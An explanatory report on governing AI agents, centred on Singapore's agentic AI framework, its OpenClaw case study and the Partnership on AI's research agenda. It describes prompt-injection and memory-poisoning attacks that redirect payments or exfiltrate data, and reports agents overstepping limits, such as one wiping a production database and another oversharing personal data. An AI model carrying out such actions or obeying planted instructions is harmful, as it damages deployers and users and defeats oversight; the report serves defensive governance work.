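# Governing AI agents: autonomy, chains of delegation and behaviour that changes in operation

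## What AI agents are and what governing them involves

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. In most current agents, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses the steps. While a chatbot can summarise an unpaid invoice, an agent can also check it against the company's records and pay it. Governing agents means deciding what they may do, on whose authority and under what checks, and who is responsible for the result. Companies decide this for the agents they use, and governments do so through laws, standards and guidance.

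No sharp line separates AI agents from other AI systems. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, calls a system more "agentic" the better it can pursue complex goals in complex surroundings, and adapt to the unexpected, with little direct supervision. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes the boundary with other kinds of AI as blurry and still evolving. Sources also differ on whether "agentic AI" must involve more than one agent. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an article on the OECD's AI site, reserves the term for several coordinated agents, whereas the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), applies it to systems of one agent or many. The wider usage is more practical because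 problems can start with a single agent. In this report, an *agentic system* is therefore one or more agents together with their instructions, memory, tools, permissions and controls, and the *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to use.

### How an agent pays an invoice

Suppose a clerk forwards a supplier's invoice for €4,200 to an agent and asks it to pay. The agent's central component is the model, which reads and produces text. Along with the clerk's request, the model receives instructions that the deployer wrote beforehand in ordinary language. These might require the agent to pay only invoices that match a purchase order and to refer anything above €10,000 to the finance manager. The model may also receive material from memory, a store of information from earlier sessions or company records, such as a note that this supplier bills in two instalments. It uses all this to write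 a plan to open the invoice, find the purchase order, compare the amounts, check the bank details, schedule the payment and file the receipt.

A model cannot open a file or move money by itself, so an agent needs tools, which are programs the model can call. The model writes a short structured request, for instance to look up purchase order 1187. The software around the model runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then chooses its next step based on that result. If the purchase order turns out to be for €3,900, the plan changes. The loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete or something else stops it.

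The connections are standardised by protocols such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, for exchanges between agents and tools, and Google's Agent2Agent Protocol, for exchanges between agents. The company's agent could use the latter to ask the supplier's billing agent about the missing €300. IMDA also counts safety controls and a log of the agent's actions, another safety component, as parts of an agent. The controls include limits on access, automatic guardrails that check for forbidden behaviour, and requirements for human approval.

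The loop also exposes the agent to *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The invoice might contain, in white letters on a white page, a sentence directing payment to a new bank account. The clerk never sees the sentence, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the deployer's instructions, with nothing that reliably marks which text is instruction and which is data. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give the example of phishing emails whose hidden prompts lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Chatbots have the same weakness, but an attacker who influences an agent can cause it to make a payment, not just give a bad answer.

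### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's *action-space* is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Its *autonomy* is how far it decides for itself how to pursue its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The invoice agent's read access to the purchase ledger and write access to the bank account help determine its action-space, while its autonomy depends on whether it follows a fixed checklist and whether the clerk confirms each payment.

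The two vary independently, as IMDA illustrates with an agent for software engineering:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to open one; cannot write to files or reach the web | Browses the web and reads and modifies files, but only with human approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write to files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases new features on its own |

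An accounts department could likewise let an agent search the ledgers freely for duplicate invoices without any power to pay, or give it full payment powers and have a clerk confirm every transfer.

The two settings affect risk differently. IMDA places the scope of an agent's actions among the factors that determine how much damage a failure does, and autonomy among those that determine how likely a failure is. This division is a useful starting point, but it is imperfect. If an attacker takes over the payment tool, a strict checklist in the agent's instructions offers little protection, and the extent of the agent's bank access determines the size of the possible loss. The action-space of computer-use agents is even harder to bound, because their main tool is an entire computer with a browser and they can do more or less whatever a person at the keyboard could.

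### Agents in combination

Deployers often divide a task among several agents. In a *sequential* arrangement, each agent's output becomes the next one's input. To pay an invoice, one agent extracts the amount and bank details, another matches them to the purchase order, and a third schedules the payment. In a *supervisor* arrangement, one agent coordinates specialists and calls them as it would call tools. It might, for example, call a tax agent only for foreign invoices. In a *swarm*, agents work at the same time and hand off to one another as needed. IMDA advises that a well-defined procedure suits the sequential pattern, while open-ended inquiry may benefit from a swarm. Paying an invoice is a well-defined procedure, but investigating a suspected fraud across a year of invoices might justify a swarm. Some systems also create their own sub-agents for parts of a task, so the deployer may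 not know in advance how many agents will take part.

Dividing work among agents has a security advantage because the deployer can give each agent only the access its task requires, a principle called *least privilege*. The agent that opens emailed invoices, and is therefore exposed to any text planted in them, needs no access to the bank. But the agent with bank access acts on whatever the email-reading agent passes along, so the advantage remains only if something checks that material first.

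### How the payment can go wrong

A deployer can leave too much to the agent. Suppose the bank details on the invoice differ from those on file. A careful clerk would telephone the supplier. An agent with instructions to clear the day's invoices and write access to supplier records might update the record and pay, with every step within its permissions. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant that is supposed to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake but instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, in May 2026 an agent doing a routine job at PocketOS, a software company serving automotive businesses, found that its credentials did not match and wiped the company's whole production database, including backups. The company's chief executive blamed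 a blanket permission to run deletion commands without user confirmation.

Authority can also pass further than anyone intended. The clerk is allowed to approve payments of up to €5,000. When she hands over the invoice, she passes some of that authority to the agent, which passes it on again by asking a payment agent to transfer the money. Such a sequence of handoffs is called a *delegation chain*. The payment agent receives the request from a trusted source and may be unable to check whether a person approved this supplier and this amount. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent that has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and that other agents have come to rely on. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to gain the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve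 payments. The logs look legitimate because every action ran under the trusted agent's identity.

Changes after approval create further problems. Suppose the finance manager approved the agent in January, after it had handled 200 test invoices correctly. By June the vendor has replaced the model with a newer version, the memory has filled with exceptions that clerks once allowed, and someone has connected a currency-conversion tool. *Behavioural drift* is a change over time in how a deployed agent acts on comparable tasks, whatever its cause. Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, a working paper from the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, links drift to adaptability. Persistent memory and continuous learning make an agent more useful the longer it runs, so a deployer cannot simply remove them to prevent drift.

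A change of surroundings can have a similar effect. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe Anthropic's experiments with an agent that ran an office vending machine. After early losses, an improved version did much better in the company's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This was a new deployment rather than drift, but anyone who had approved the agent based on its record in Anthropic's offices would still have missed the problem.

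### Static rules

Organisations control much of their software with *static rules*, meaning classifications, approvals or permissions that are set in advance and not updated when the system or its circumstances change. Fixed rules are easy to check, and an agent cannot use access it was never given, even if an attacker plants persuasive instructions in the text it reads. But an agent's tools, memory and tasks can all change while the rules stay the same. Different kinds of static rule depend on different things not changing.

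A *risk class in law* attaches duties to a category of use. Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws cover, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Paying suppliers is not among them. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), what matters for the company that supplies an agent is how deployers will use it, so the class can change even if the model does not. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, published by AAIF, an industry foundation for open agent standards, gives the example of a document summariser that may carry few duties until someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues object that an agent's risk also grows when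 it gains new powers, which may have little to do with its intended purpose. Raising the invoice agent's payment limit from €5,000 to €5 million would not change its legal class.

A *one-time approval* is a judgement, before release, that a particular system is fit for use. The AI Act's version is the conformity assessment, which a high-risk system will have to pass before it goes on the market and again after any "substantial modification". The earliest of these duties apply from December 2027. The Act also requires monitoring after release. The weak point of this arrangement is deciding when a changed system has become a different one. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of a hospital system that prioritises emergency patients. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds fairness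 constraints, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes outside the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy remains steady. The provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians want a full re-assessment. A company that approves an invoice agent internally faces the same question, with fewer procedures for answering it.

A *fixed permission* is access that a deployer grants once and the system does not check again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up, not at each action, because an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. In their example, a customer-support agent keeps relying on stored authorisations after an attacker compromises its scheduling component, and the attacker reaches account functions that should have required a new check for every request. The invoice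 agent would likewise still have access to the bank on the day the company froze payments to a supplier under investigation.

These rules may fail for different reasons. A risk class can become outdated when the agent's use changes, an approval when the system changes, and a permission when the circumstances of a single action change, perhaps within seconds. If so, the rules need different fixes. A new conformity assessment every month, for example, would not correct an outdated bank permission. This is a hypothesis, and only evidence from agents in operation can show whether it is right.

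### A short history of agent governance

Shavit and colleagues wrote their white paper in 2023, when, they wrote, a model such as GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. *Visibility into AI Agents* followed in January 2024. Think tanks and non-profits then took up the subject. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) produced a field guide, *AI Agent Governance*. In September 2025 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, issued *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* and *AI Agents & Global Governance*. On 30 September it published a research agenda, *Preparing for AI Agent Governance*.

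Many official documents on AI agents appeared in 2026. IMDA launched its framework at Davos in January and describes it as the first specifically for agentic AI, according to Glassman's *Agentic AI Governance Doesn't Have to Be Complicated* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) dates the revised version to 20 May. In February, the OECD published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published an agentic AI profile, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. By then the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also begun an initiative on agent standards, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026). The six cyber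 security agencies published their joint guidance in May. In October, three US agencies released voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Data protection authorities in France, Spain and the United Kingdom have also published commentary, which Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* tracks.

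Companies vary in how they assess the risks of agents. Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, examined reports that 31 organisations submitted under a voluntary scheme for developers of advanced AI, and found that 26 of them build or deploy agents. Twenty reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including its tools, memory and connections, rather than just the model. Some of the others may do so without reporting it, but organisations that volunteer for such a scheme are probably more careful than most.

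## Singapore's framework and the Partnership on AI's research agenda

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* sets out what organisations now using agents need to look at to assess a whole agentic system, not only the model inside it. In 2025, the Partnership on AI judged that governments did not yet know enough about agents to write good rules for them, and it drew up a list of questions to answer first.

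### The framework as a document

IMDA wrote the framework, and Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced it on 22 January 2026. It extends a general framework for AI that Singapore introduced in 2020. According to her ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), the framework is intended for organisations that deploy agents, whether they develop the agents in-house or use someone else's.

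The framework is voluntary. Companies face no penalty for ignoring it, and those that follow it do not have to report to IMDA or pass an audit. Much of the advice is accordingly phrased as things organisations "should consider". IMDA calls the framework a living document and invites companies to send feedback and accounts of their own deployments.

IMDA groups its advice under four dimensions. The first is to assess and bound the risks upfront. The deployer decides whether a task suits an agent, estimates how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do, and then limits the agent's tools, access and autonomy. The finance manager, for example, might let the invoice agent match invoices to purchase orders but not change a supplier's bank details. The second dimension is to make humans meaningfully accountable. This means deciding who is responsible for what among managers, product teams,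 security staff, users and outside vendors, and which steps need a person's approval.

The third dimension is technical controls and processes, which cover design, testing, gradual release and monitoring. The fourth is end-user responsibility. People who deal with an agent should know what it can do and whom to contact when it goes wrong, and employees who work with one need training. They also need enough practice at the underlying job to do it without the agent, for example by paying invoices by hand when it is unavailable.

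IMDA describes a loop, although the order of the dimensions suggests a process that ends once the agent is running. If a deployer detects an anomaly during implementation or monitoring, it should go back to the earlier dimensions, re-assess the risks and tighten the limits if necessary. For example, if the invoice agent pays one supplier twice, the company should recover the money and restart the agent, but it should also ask whether the agent should have been able to make the second payment without approval. This partly fixes the weakness of a one-time approval, but it depends on someone noticing the anomaly. Gradual drift may never set off an alarm, and IMDA separately recommends a review when the model, the tools or the business context changes.

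The May revision, version 1.5, was released at a technology summit (MLex, *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit*, 2026) and followed feedback from more than 60 companies. Many of the additions concern whole systems rather than single agents. IMDA added a discussion of risks that arise when many agents interact, and two factors for risk assessment: the complexity of the system, and reliance on agents that another company provides or operates. It also separated companies that provide agent platforms from those that build applications in its account of the supply chain. The revision advises deployers on when to prefer hard technical limits to written instructions, how to review changes to a running system, and how to tell whether human reviewers have started to approve everything. It has 14 case studies, including one of IMDA's own. The law firm Baker McKenzie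 advises organisations that deploy agents to check their internal controls against the revised text.

### The framework applied to OpenClaw

IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), published six days before version 1.5, applies all four dimensions to a single agent, OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that started as a hobby project and spread very quickly after its release in November 2025. Users give it instructions through WhatsApp, Slack and similar services. It reads their files, remembers their preferences and gains new abilities from "skills", files of instructions and code that anyone can write and share. IMDA drew on the experience of Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), its Cyber Security Agency and companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent.

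The features that make OpenClaw useful also make it dangerous. By default it has the privileges of the account that installed it, so it can open any file that the user can, including stored access keys. In a shared Slack channel it may take instructions from anyone in the channel. It sends messages and files to an outside model provider, sometimes without the user realising. By late April 2026 a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, including over 100 of high severity and more than 10 critical ones. Its developers have fixed many, but new ones keep appearing. The security company Koi Security also found malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace, 341 on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February.

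An attacker can use an agent's long-term memory to split an attack into separate instructions that each look reasonable alone. In IMDA's example, the attacker plants two notes in the agent's memory. One is an instruction to gather all relevant data in a single place when preparing a financial report. The other is an instruction to export any such collection to an external backup location. When the agent next prepares a report, it follows both and sends the company's financial data to the attacker. Restarting the agent does not help, because the notes are still in its memory.

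For the first dimension, IMDA advises organisations not to use the open-source version in critical systems, and individuals not to use it for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. It applies least privilege by recommending several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with access to everything. It also recommends running the agents on a dedicated device or an isolated cloud machine. An ordinary software container may not isolate them well enough, because it shares parts of the underlying system and a program can sometimes break out of it.

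The advice on human accountability is to let the agent do low-risk work on its own but to require human approval before it moves money, deletes critical data, runs code in live systems or writes to outsiders on the organisation's behalf. Where possible, the software around the agent should enforce this requirement, because the agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that appears only in its instructions.

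The third dimension contains 18 of the 27 recommendations. One group covers controls that the agent must not be able to change. Logging, network limits and the shutdown mechanism cannot contain an agent that can switch them off, so they belong in a separate layer that it cannot reach. The agent also has no access to real passwords. It sends each request with a placeholder, and a separate program substitutes the real credential from a secure store. An attacker who takes over the agent then finds no password to steal, but could still misuse any requests the separate program lets through.

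IMDA also wants deployers to try to break these arrangements before relying on them. They might ask OpenClaw to "clean up the folder" and check that it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything. Once the agent is running, they should keep its logs in a permanent location, because every restart clears the default one. After any sign of compromise, they should rebuild the agent from a clean copy. If its memory is stored separately, as it often is in cloud systems, they may have to restore that too.

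For the fourth dimension, the framework makes one recommendation, which is to train employees or give them clear guidance on what the agent can access and which actions need approval. This is little guidance for a product that many people install for themselves, with no employer to train them. The recommendation reflects the framework's focus on organisations.

The loop connects these measures. Suppose monitoring shows that OpenClaw called an unfamiliar tool shortly after someone installed a new skill. The organisation would deal with the incident by rebuilding the agent and replacing its credentials. It would then return to the first dimension and ask whether the agent needed that skill, or should accept new skills at all.

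A user who followed all 27 recommendations would have a much safer but less useful assistant. People install OpenClaw because it can see their files, read their messages and work while they do something else, and IMDA advises restricting all three. IMDA accepts that safety and helpfulness conflict here, and advises users to take on the extra risk deliberately rather than by leaving the default settings in place. The case study contains no results from a deployment that followed the full list, so it shows how to apply the framework but not how much harm this prevents. IMDA describes the document as a starting point.

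### What the Partnership on AI wants policymakers to find out

The Partnership on AI lists the 20 members of its Policy Steering Committee in *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026*. The members include people from Apple, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mastercard and Hugging Face, as well as the OECD, the BBC, the Gates Foundation and advocacy organisations such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

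The first of the Partnership's three September 2025 papers on agents recommended automated monitoring to detect failures while an agent is acting. The second, *AI Agents & Global Governance*, dealt with harms that cross borders and with effects on human rights. A company in one country may run an agent on servers in a second and cause losses in a third, and no single regulator has authority over the whole sequence. The brief looked to three existing kinds of tool for managing such harms: international law, non-binding global norms and mechanisms for holding governments and companies to account. As Partnership on AI's *Shaping Global AI Governance at the 80th UNGA* (2025) explains, the brief was timed to coincide with the United Nations' work that month to launch a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and set up a scientific panel on AI, which the Partnership expected to take up agents.

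The research agenda, *Preparing for AI Agent Governance*, came last. Jacob Pratt and Thalia Khan wrote it on the premise that nobody yet knew how people would use agents or what the effects would be. Problems with reliability and security were holding back adoption at the time, which gave policymakers a chance to prepare. The agenda groups 12 main questions and 45 sub-questions under three requirements for governing agents well.

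| Requirement | Main questions |
|---|---|
| **Foundational understanding** | How do agents differ from existing AI systems? Which existing laws and policies are relevant to them? How are different jurisdictions responding? |
| **Impact assessment** | How will people use agents and get access to them? How large might the benefits be? How large might the risks be? Where will the market correct problems by itself? |
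| **Intervention evaluation** | How might policymakers set up schemes such as regulatory sandboxes? How might they arrange documentation and monitoring after release? How might they encourage or design supporting infrastructure? How might they run licensing, audits and assurance? How might they use supply and demand to encourage beneficial adoption? |

The question about markets may matter most to a government deciding where to intervene. If the invoice agent overpays suppliers, the company that deployed it loses the money and has a strong reason to change vendors, so a regulator may have little to add. If a recruitment agent wrongly rejects qualified applicants, the loss falls on people who did not choose the agent and may never learn why they were rejected. The employer might not notice either. A government that could distinguish these two kinds of harm would know where it needs rules.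 Answering the question about existing law would reduce the number of new rules needed, since contract law or data protection law may already cover some of the harms that markets don't correct.

The Partnership recommends that policymakers gather evidence before they adopt prescriptive regulation, which specifies in detail what a company must do. It favours sandboxes and testbeds for this, controlled settings where developers try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. Rules based on guesses about agents could forbid harmless uses and miss harmful ones. A supervised trial limits how many people a failure can hurt and lets the regulator learn how the technology works.

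Researchers outside the Partnership support parts of this argument. Brookings' *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* concludes that laboratory benchmarks cannot replace tests in realistic conditions, because agents' behaviour changes as they interact with users and workplaces. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* says that a shortage of realistic, repeatable test environments limits safety research on systems with many agents. Much existing work uses simplified games. The Foundation wants to fund environments where many advanced agents interact over long periods with realistic tools, memory and budgets.

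Singapore has already run a sandbox of this kind. Google, IMDA, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency tested computer-use agents on possible public-sector tasks, such as helping citizens apply for social assistance. In what IMDA calls a significant number of cases, the agent entered personal details that the application did not need. The logs of its reasoning showed that it sometimes judged these details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had received. In another test, the agent sometimes went to arbitrary web addresses when a chatbot told it to. The testers found both faults before any citizen depended on the system, and they could identify specific fixes from the logs.

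This is good evidence that sandboxes reveal faults, but not that they lead to better regulation. Companies that volunteer may bring the systems they expect to do well, and a short trial is unlikely to reveal drift that takes months to develop.

The Partnership's priorities for 2026 move from questions towards tasks and put agents first. It wants secure protocols and transparency standards for agents that work together, and an agreed description of who does what in the supply chain. It also wants better tests, including good practice for high-stakes sectors such as finance; controlled environments for trying out governance methods; and more work on liability. It calls for privacy protection alongside monitoring. A monitor that records everything the invoice agent does also records the clerk's working day and the suppliers' bank details, so somebody has to decide who may see the records. A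 separate priority on international coordination includes the deployment of agents across borders.

### Advice now and research first

IMDA and the Partnership drew different conclusions from the same uncertainty. Companies are already deploying agents, so IMDA collected the best practices it could find and committed to revising them. The Partnership was advising people who write binding rules. The two approaches are compatible because a voluntary guide that proves wrong is easier to correct than a law.

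The roles of Singapore and the Partnership overlap. Singapore also convenes researchers to set priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) came out of an international meeting in May 2026, and its revisions reflect the wider use of autonomous agents. IMDA's framework also leaves open questions that could fit the Partnership's agenda. It notes that researchers are still studying how far systems of many agents create new kinds of risk, and that current identity systems do not work well when one agent acts for several people with different permissions. The Partnership's call for an agreed description of the supply chain also resembles IMDA's work in version 1.5 of the framework, which separated platform providers from application developers.

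### Objections and evidence of use

The weakness of voluntary guidance is that careful companies are the most likely to follow it, while a careless deployer loses nothing by ignoring it. IMDA can reply that it revised the framework within four months of launch, whereas the EU AI Act's first duties for high-risk systems apply more than three years after the Act entered into force. Quick revision matters when the technology changes this fast, but it does not get careless companies to follow the guidance.

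Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a company follows the framework. The case studies are the main evidence of adoption, and the participating organisations supplied most of the details. The results they quantify are savings in money or time. Dayos, an automation company, cut its software licensing costs by $121,000 a year when an agent took over its internal IT requests. Cyber Sierra, which builds agents for compliance work, cut the time a questionnaire took from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. None of the framework's case studies gives comparable figures for errors or security incidents before and after the controls were introduced.

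Some of the practices are also older than the guidance. GovTech introduced two coding agents in October 2025, three months before the framework existed. It limited them at first to its own staff and to low-risk systems, and barred them from connecting to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. Other organisations can copy this sensible rollout, but the framework cannot have caused it. Version 1.5 is therefore better evidence of what careful deployers do than of what the framework has changed.

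Industry had a large part in writing the framework. IMDA's acknowledgements are divided into industry and government agencies, and the industry list has 62 names, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Tencent, which all sell AI products. The law firm Rajah & Tann reports that it contributed some of the additions in version 1.5. Companies that sell agents have an interest in guidance that makes deployment look manageable. The same concern applies to the Partnership, because its steering committee includes Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mastercard and the AI assurance company Resaro, all of which are also in IMDA's acknowledgements.

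The defence is that the people who run agents know how they fail. Cyber Sierra's team found that its agent gave wrong answers because it was reading expired versions of company documents. They fixed this by recording version and expiry dates so that the agent received only current documents. A regulator would be unlikely to think of this problem unaided. The Partnership's committee also includes several critics of the industry, but IMDA's acknowledgements list no obvious representative of the people whom agents screen, refuse or charge.

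*Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a Cooperative AI Foundation memo from a 2026 workshop with Brookings, makes the broader objection that current frameworks are not equipped for the risks that arise when agents from different organisations interact. Version 1.5 covers such risks, but IMDA concedes that they are harder to test for when a deployer cannot see inside the other party's system. Advice to individual deployers can only partly address these risks when no single deployer controls the outcome.

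The objection to the Partnership's approach is that it delays action. The Partnership argued for gathering evidence first partly because adoption was slow, but OpenClaw appeared less than two months after the agenda. By the spring of 2026, IMDA was writing safety advice for an agent that many people were already using. There was less time to prepare than the Partnership had supposed, and research on the agenda's 45 sub-questions could take years.

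However, the Partnership was not proposing to wait on everything. Months before the agenda, in comments on the US government's research plan, Partnership on AI (2025) had asked the government to make the robustness and reliability of agents an explicit priority. Madhulika Srikumar, who leads the Partnership's AI safety programme, co-wrote *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, which warns companies against putting off monitoring until a public failure forces them to build it. This answers part of the objection, because companies can start monitoring without waiting for research. But those that decline will face no general requirement to monitor until a government decides it has learned enough to impose one.

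Both bodies have had some influence on other institutions. Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents* reports that Singapore's Cyber Security Agency referred to the OpenClaw case study in its own advisory. IMDA cites the Partnership's failure-detection report on the question of when to involve a person, and recommends the Partnership's 2026 priorities, but not its research agenda, as further reading.

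## Deciding how much an agent may do without approval

A company that follows Singapore's framework when deploying an agent has to decide which steps the agent may take alone and which need a person's approval. The agent saves little time if a person has to approve every step, but without any approvals the company may discover a mistake only after losing money.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. IMDA, which cites the essay, distinguishes four degrees of human involvement. For the invoice agent, the two scales correspond roughly as follows.

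| User's role | How the invoice agent would work | Closest degree in Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Operator** | The clerk plans and runs the work. The agent looks up a purchase order when she asks. | *Agent proposes, human operates*: a person approves every action |
| **2. Collaborator** | The clerk and the agent divide the invoices. She can edit its work or take over at any time. | *Agent and human collaborate*: a person approves significant steps and can take over |
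| **3. Consultant** | The agent plans and does the work, but asks the clerk for advice along the way. She can request changes but may not be able to take over. | None |
| **4. Approver** | The agent contacts the clerk only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential payment. | *Agent operates, human approves*: a person approves only critical steps or deals with failures |
| **5. Observer** | The agent pays the invoices. The clerk can read the log and switch the agent off. | *Agent operates, human observes*: nobody approves anything, but someone may audit the work later |

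The two scales differ at both ends. Feng and colleagues' operator does the planning, whereas IMDA's lowest degree would also cover an agent that plans the whole job and then asks permission for each step. At the other end, Feng and colleagues' observer can only use an emergency off-switch, while IMDA's observer gives no approvals but might still be able to pause or redirect the agent. A company that says people "observe" its agent could mean either level of control.

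IMDA leaves out the consultant, who answers a different kind of question from the approver. In the essay's example, an agent writing a research report might ask the user what the report should offer at level 3, where the user is a consultant. At level 4, where the user is an approver, the agent chooses a format and asks the user to confirm it. It is easier to say yes to the second question without thinking.

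Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent stop for confirmation before every step without changing its model, tools or surroundings. A much weaker agent can run unattended if its task is narrow enough, such as doing sums with a calculator. A high score on a capability test is therefore not in itself a reason to remove approvals.

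Usage data partly support this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lengthened smoothly over several months. If capability alone determined autonomy, the runs should have jumped in length with each new model. But the developer doesn't fully control autonomy either. The model sometimes stops to ask a question, and users can turn approvals off, so an agent's autonomy in use may differ from what its developer intended.

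Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates* to make an agent's intended level of autonomy visible to others. A certificate would state the highest level at which the agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would give the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, with evidence that it stays at or below that level. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it, although minor updates could go through faster.

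The proposed test first gives the agent a set of tasks and no help. If it completes enough of them, it counts as level 5. Otherwise a person provides approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes, and the help it needed determines its level. This fits badly with the essay's argument, because an agent that fails through incompetence would get a low level, just like one designed to wait for approval, even though the incompetent agent might still act without asking anyone. A certificate would also not be much of a guide to possible harm because, as the essay points out, an agent that can earn money alone and one that needs a single click of approval to do so carry similar risks.

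### From risk factors to a decision

IMDA starts from the task and asks how much damage a failure would do and how likely one is. Impact depends on how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, what it can change, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the whole system, exposure to outside systems, and reliance on an agent that another company provides or runs. Access to outside systems affects both impact and likelihood, because attackers can use it to get in and the agent can leak data or disrupt other people's systems through it.

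The invoice agent scores badly on several of these factors. Payments leave little room for error, supplier records contain bank details, a completed transfer is hard to recover, and the agent reads documents from strangers. IMDA gives no weights or pass mark, so the company must use its own judgement. If the company rated the job as a whole, it might conclude that a clerk must approve everything, or that it should not use an agent at all.

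The company would do better to rate each step. Reading invoices and matching them to purchase orders changes nothing, so the agent can do both alone. It might also schedule small payments to known suppliers, with a day's delay so that the clerk can catch some mistakes and cancel those payments before they become irreversible. Changing a supplier's bank details is rare and dangerous, so the company can leave that to a person and give the agent no access to the function.

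IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount. The company must then decide whether it can accept the remaining risk. It may also find that it does not need an agent. If every invoice arrives in the same format, software that follows fixed rules could be cheaper and more predictable.

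### Two companies' answers

Dayos, the automation company that handed its internal IT requests to an agent, rated each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the requests into three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Typical requests | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
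| **1. Low severity, fully reversible** | 60% | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | Resolve the ticket without an engineer |
| **2. Moderate severity, partly reversible** | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| **3. High severity, hard to reverse** | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

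In the first tier, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked for help confirms it or objects. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer audits a selection of tickets every two weeks. For a second-tier ticket, the agent checks logs and queries the connected systems, then writes up the probable cause and a proposed fix. Dayos may move some third-tier work to the agent after real-world tests of safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection.

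The question about review is a useful addition to IMDA's factors, because an approval step protects nobody if the approver cannot keep up. Two features of the scheme are less convincing. It puts access requests in the fully reversible tier, but people still know what they read after their access is withdrawn, and an audit may come two weeks too late. The agent also judges how urgent and complex each ticket is, so a wrong judgement could let a ticket bypass the engineer. Permissions can limit that danger, because an agent that cannot release software to live systems can do little harm by mistaking a release request for a routine one.

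OCBC, a Singaporean bank, keeps a person in charge of every decision. Its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, must establish where its customers' wealth came from. Agents extract figures from tax submissions, property documents and company reports, draft a memo and check it. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them. People check the work after the agents have assessed the documents, and designated reviewers approve the final memo. The agents cannot accept a customer or make a credit or risk decision.

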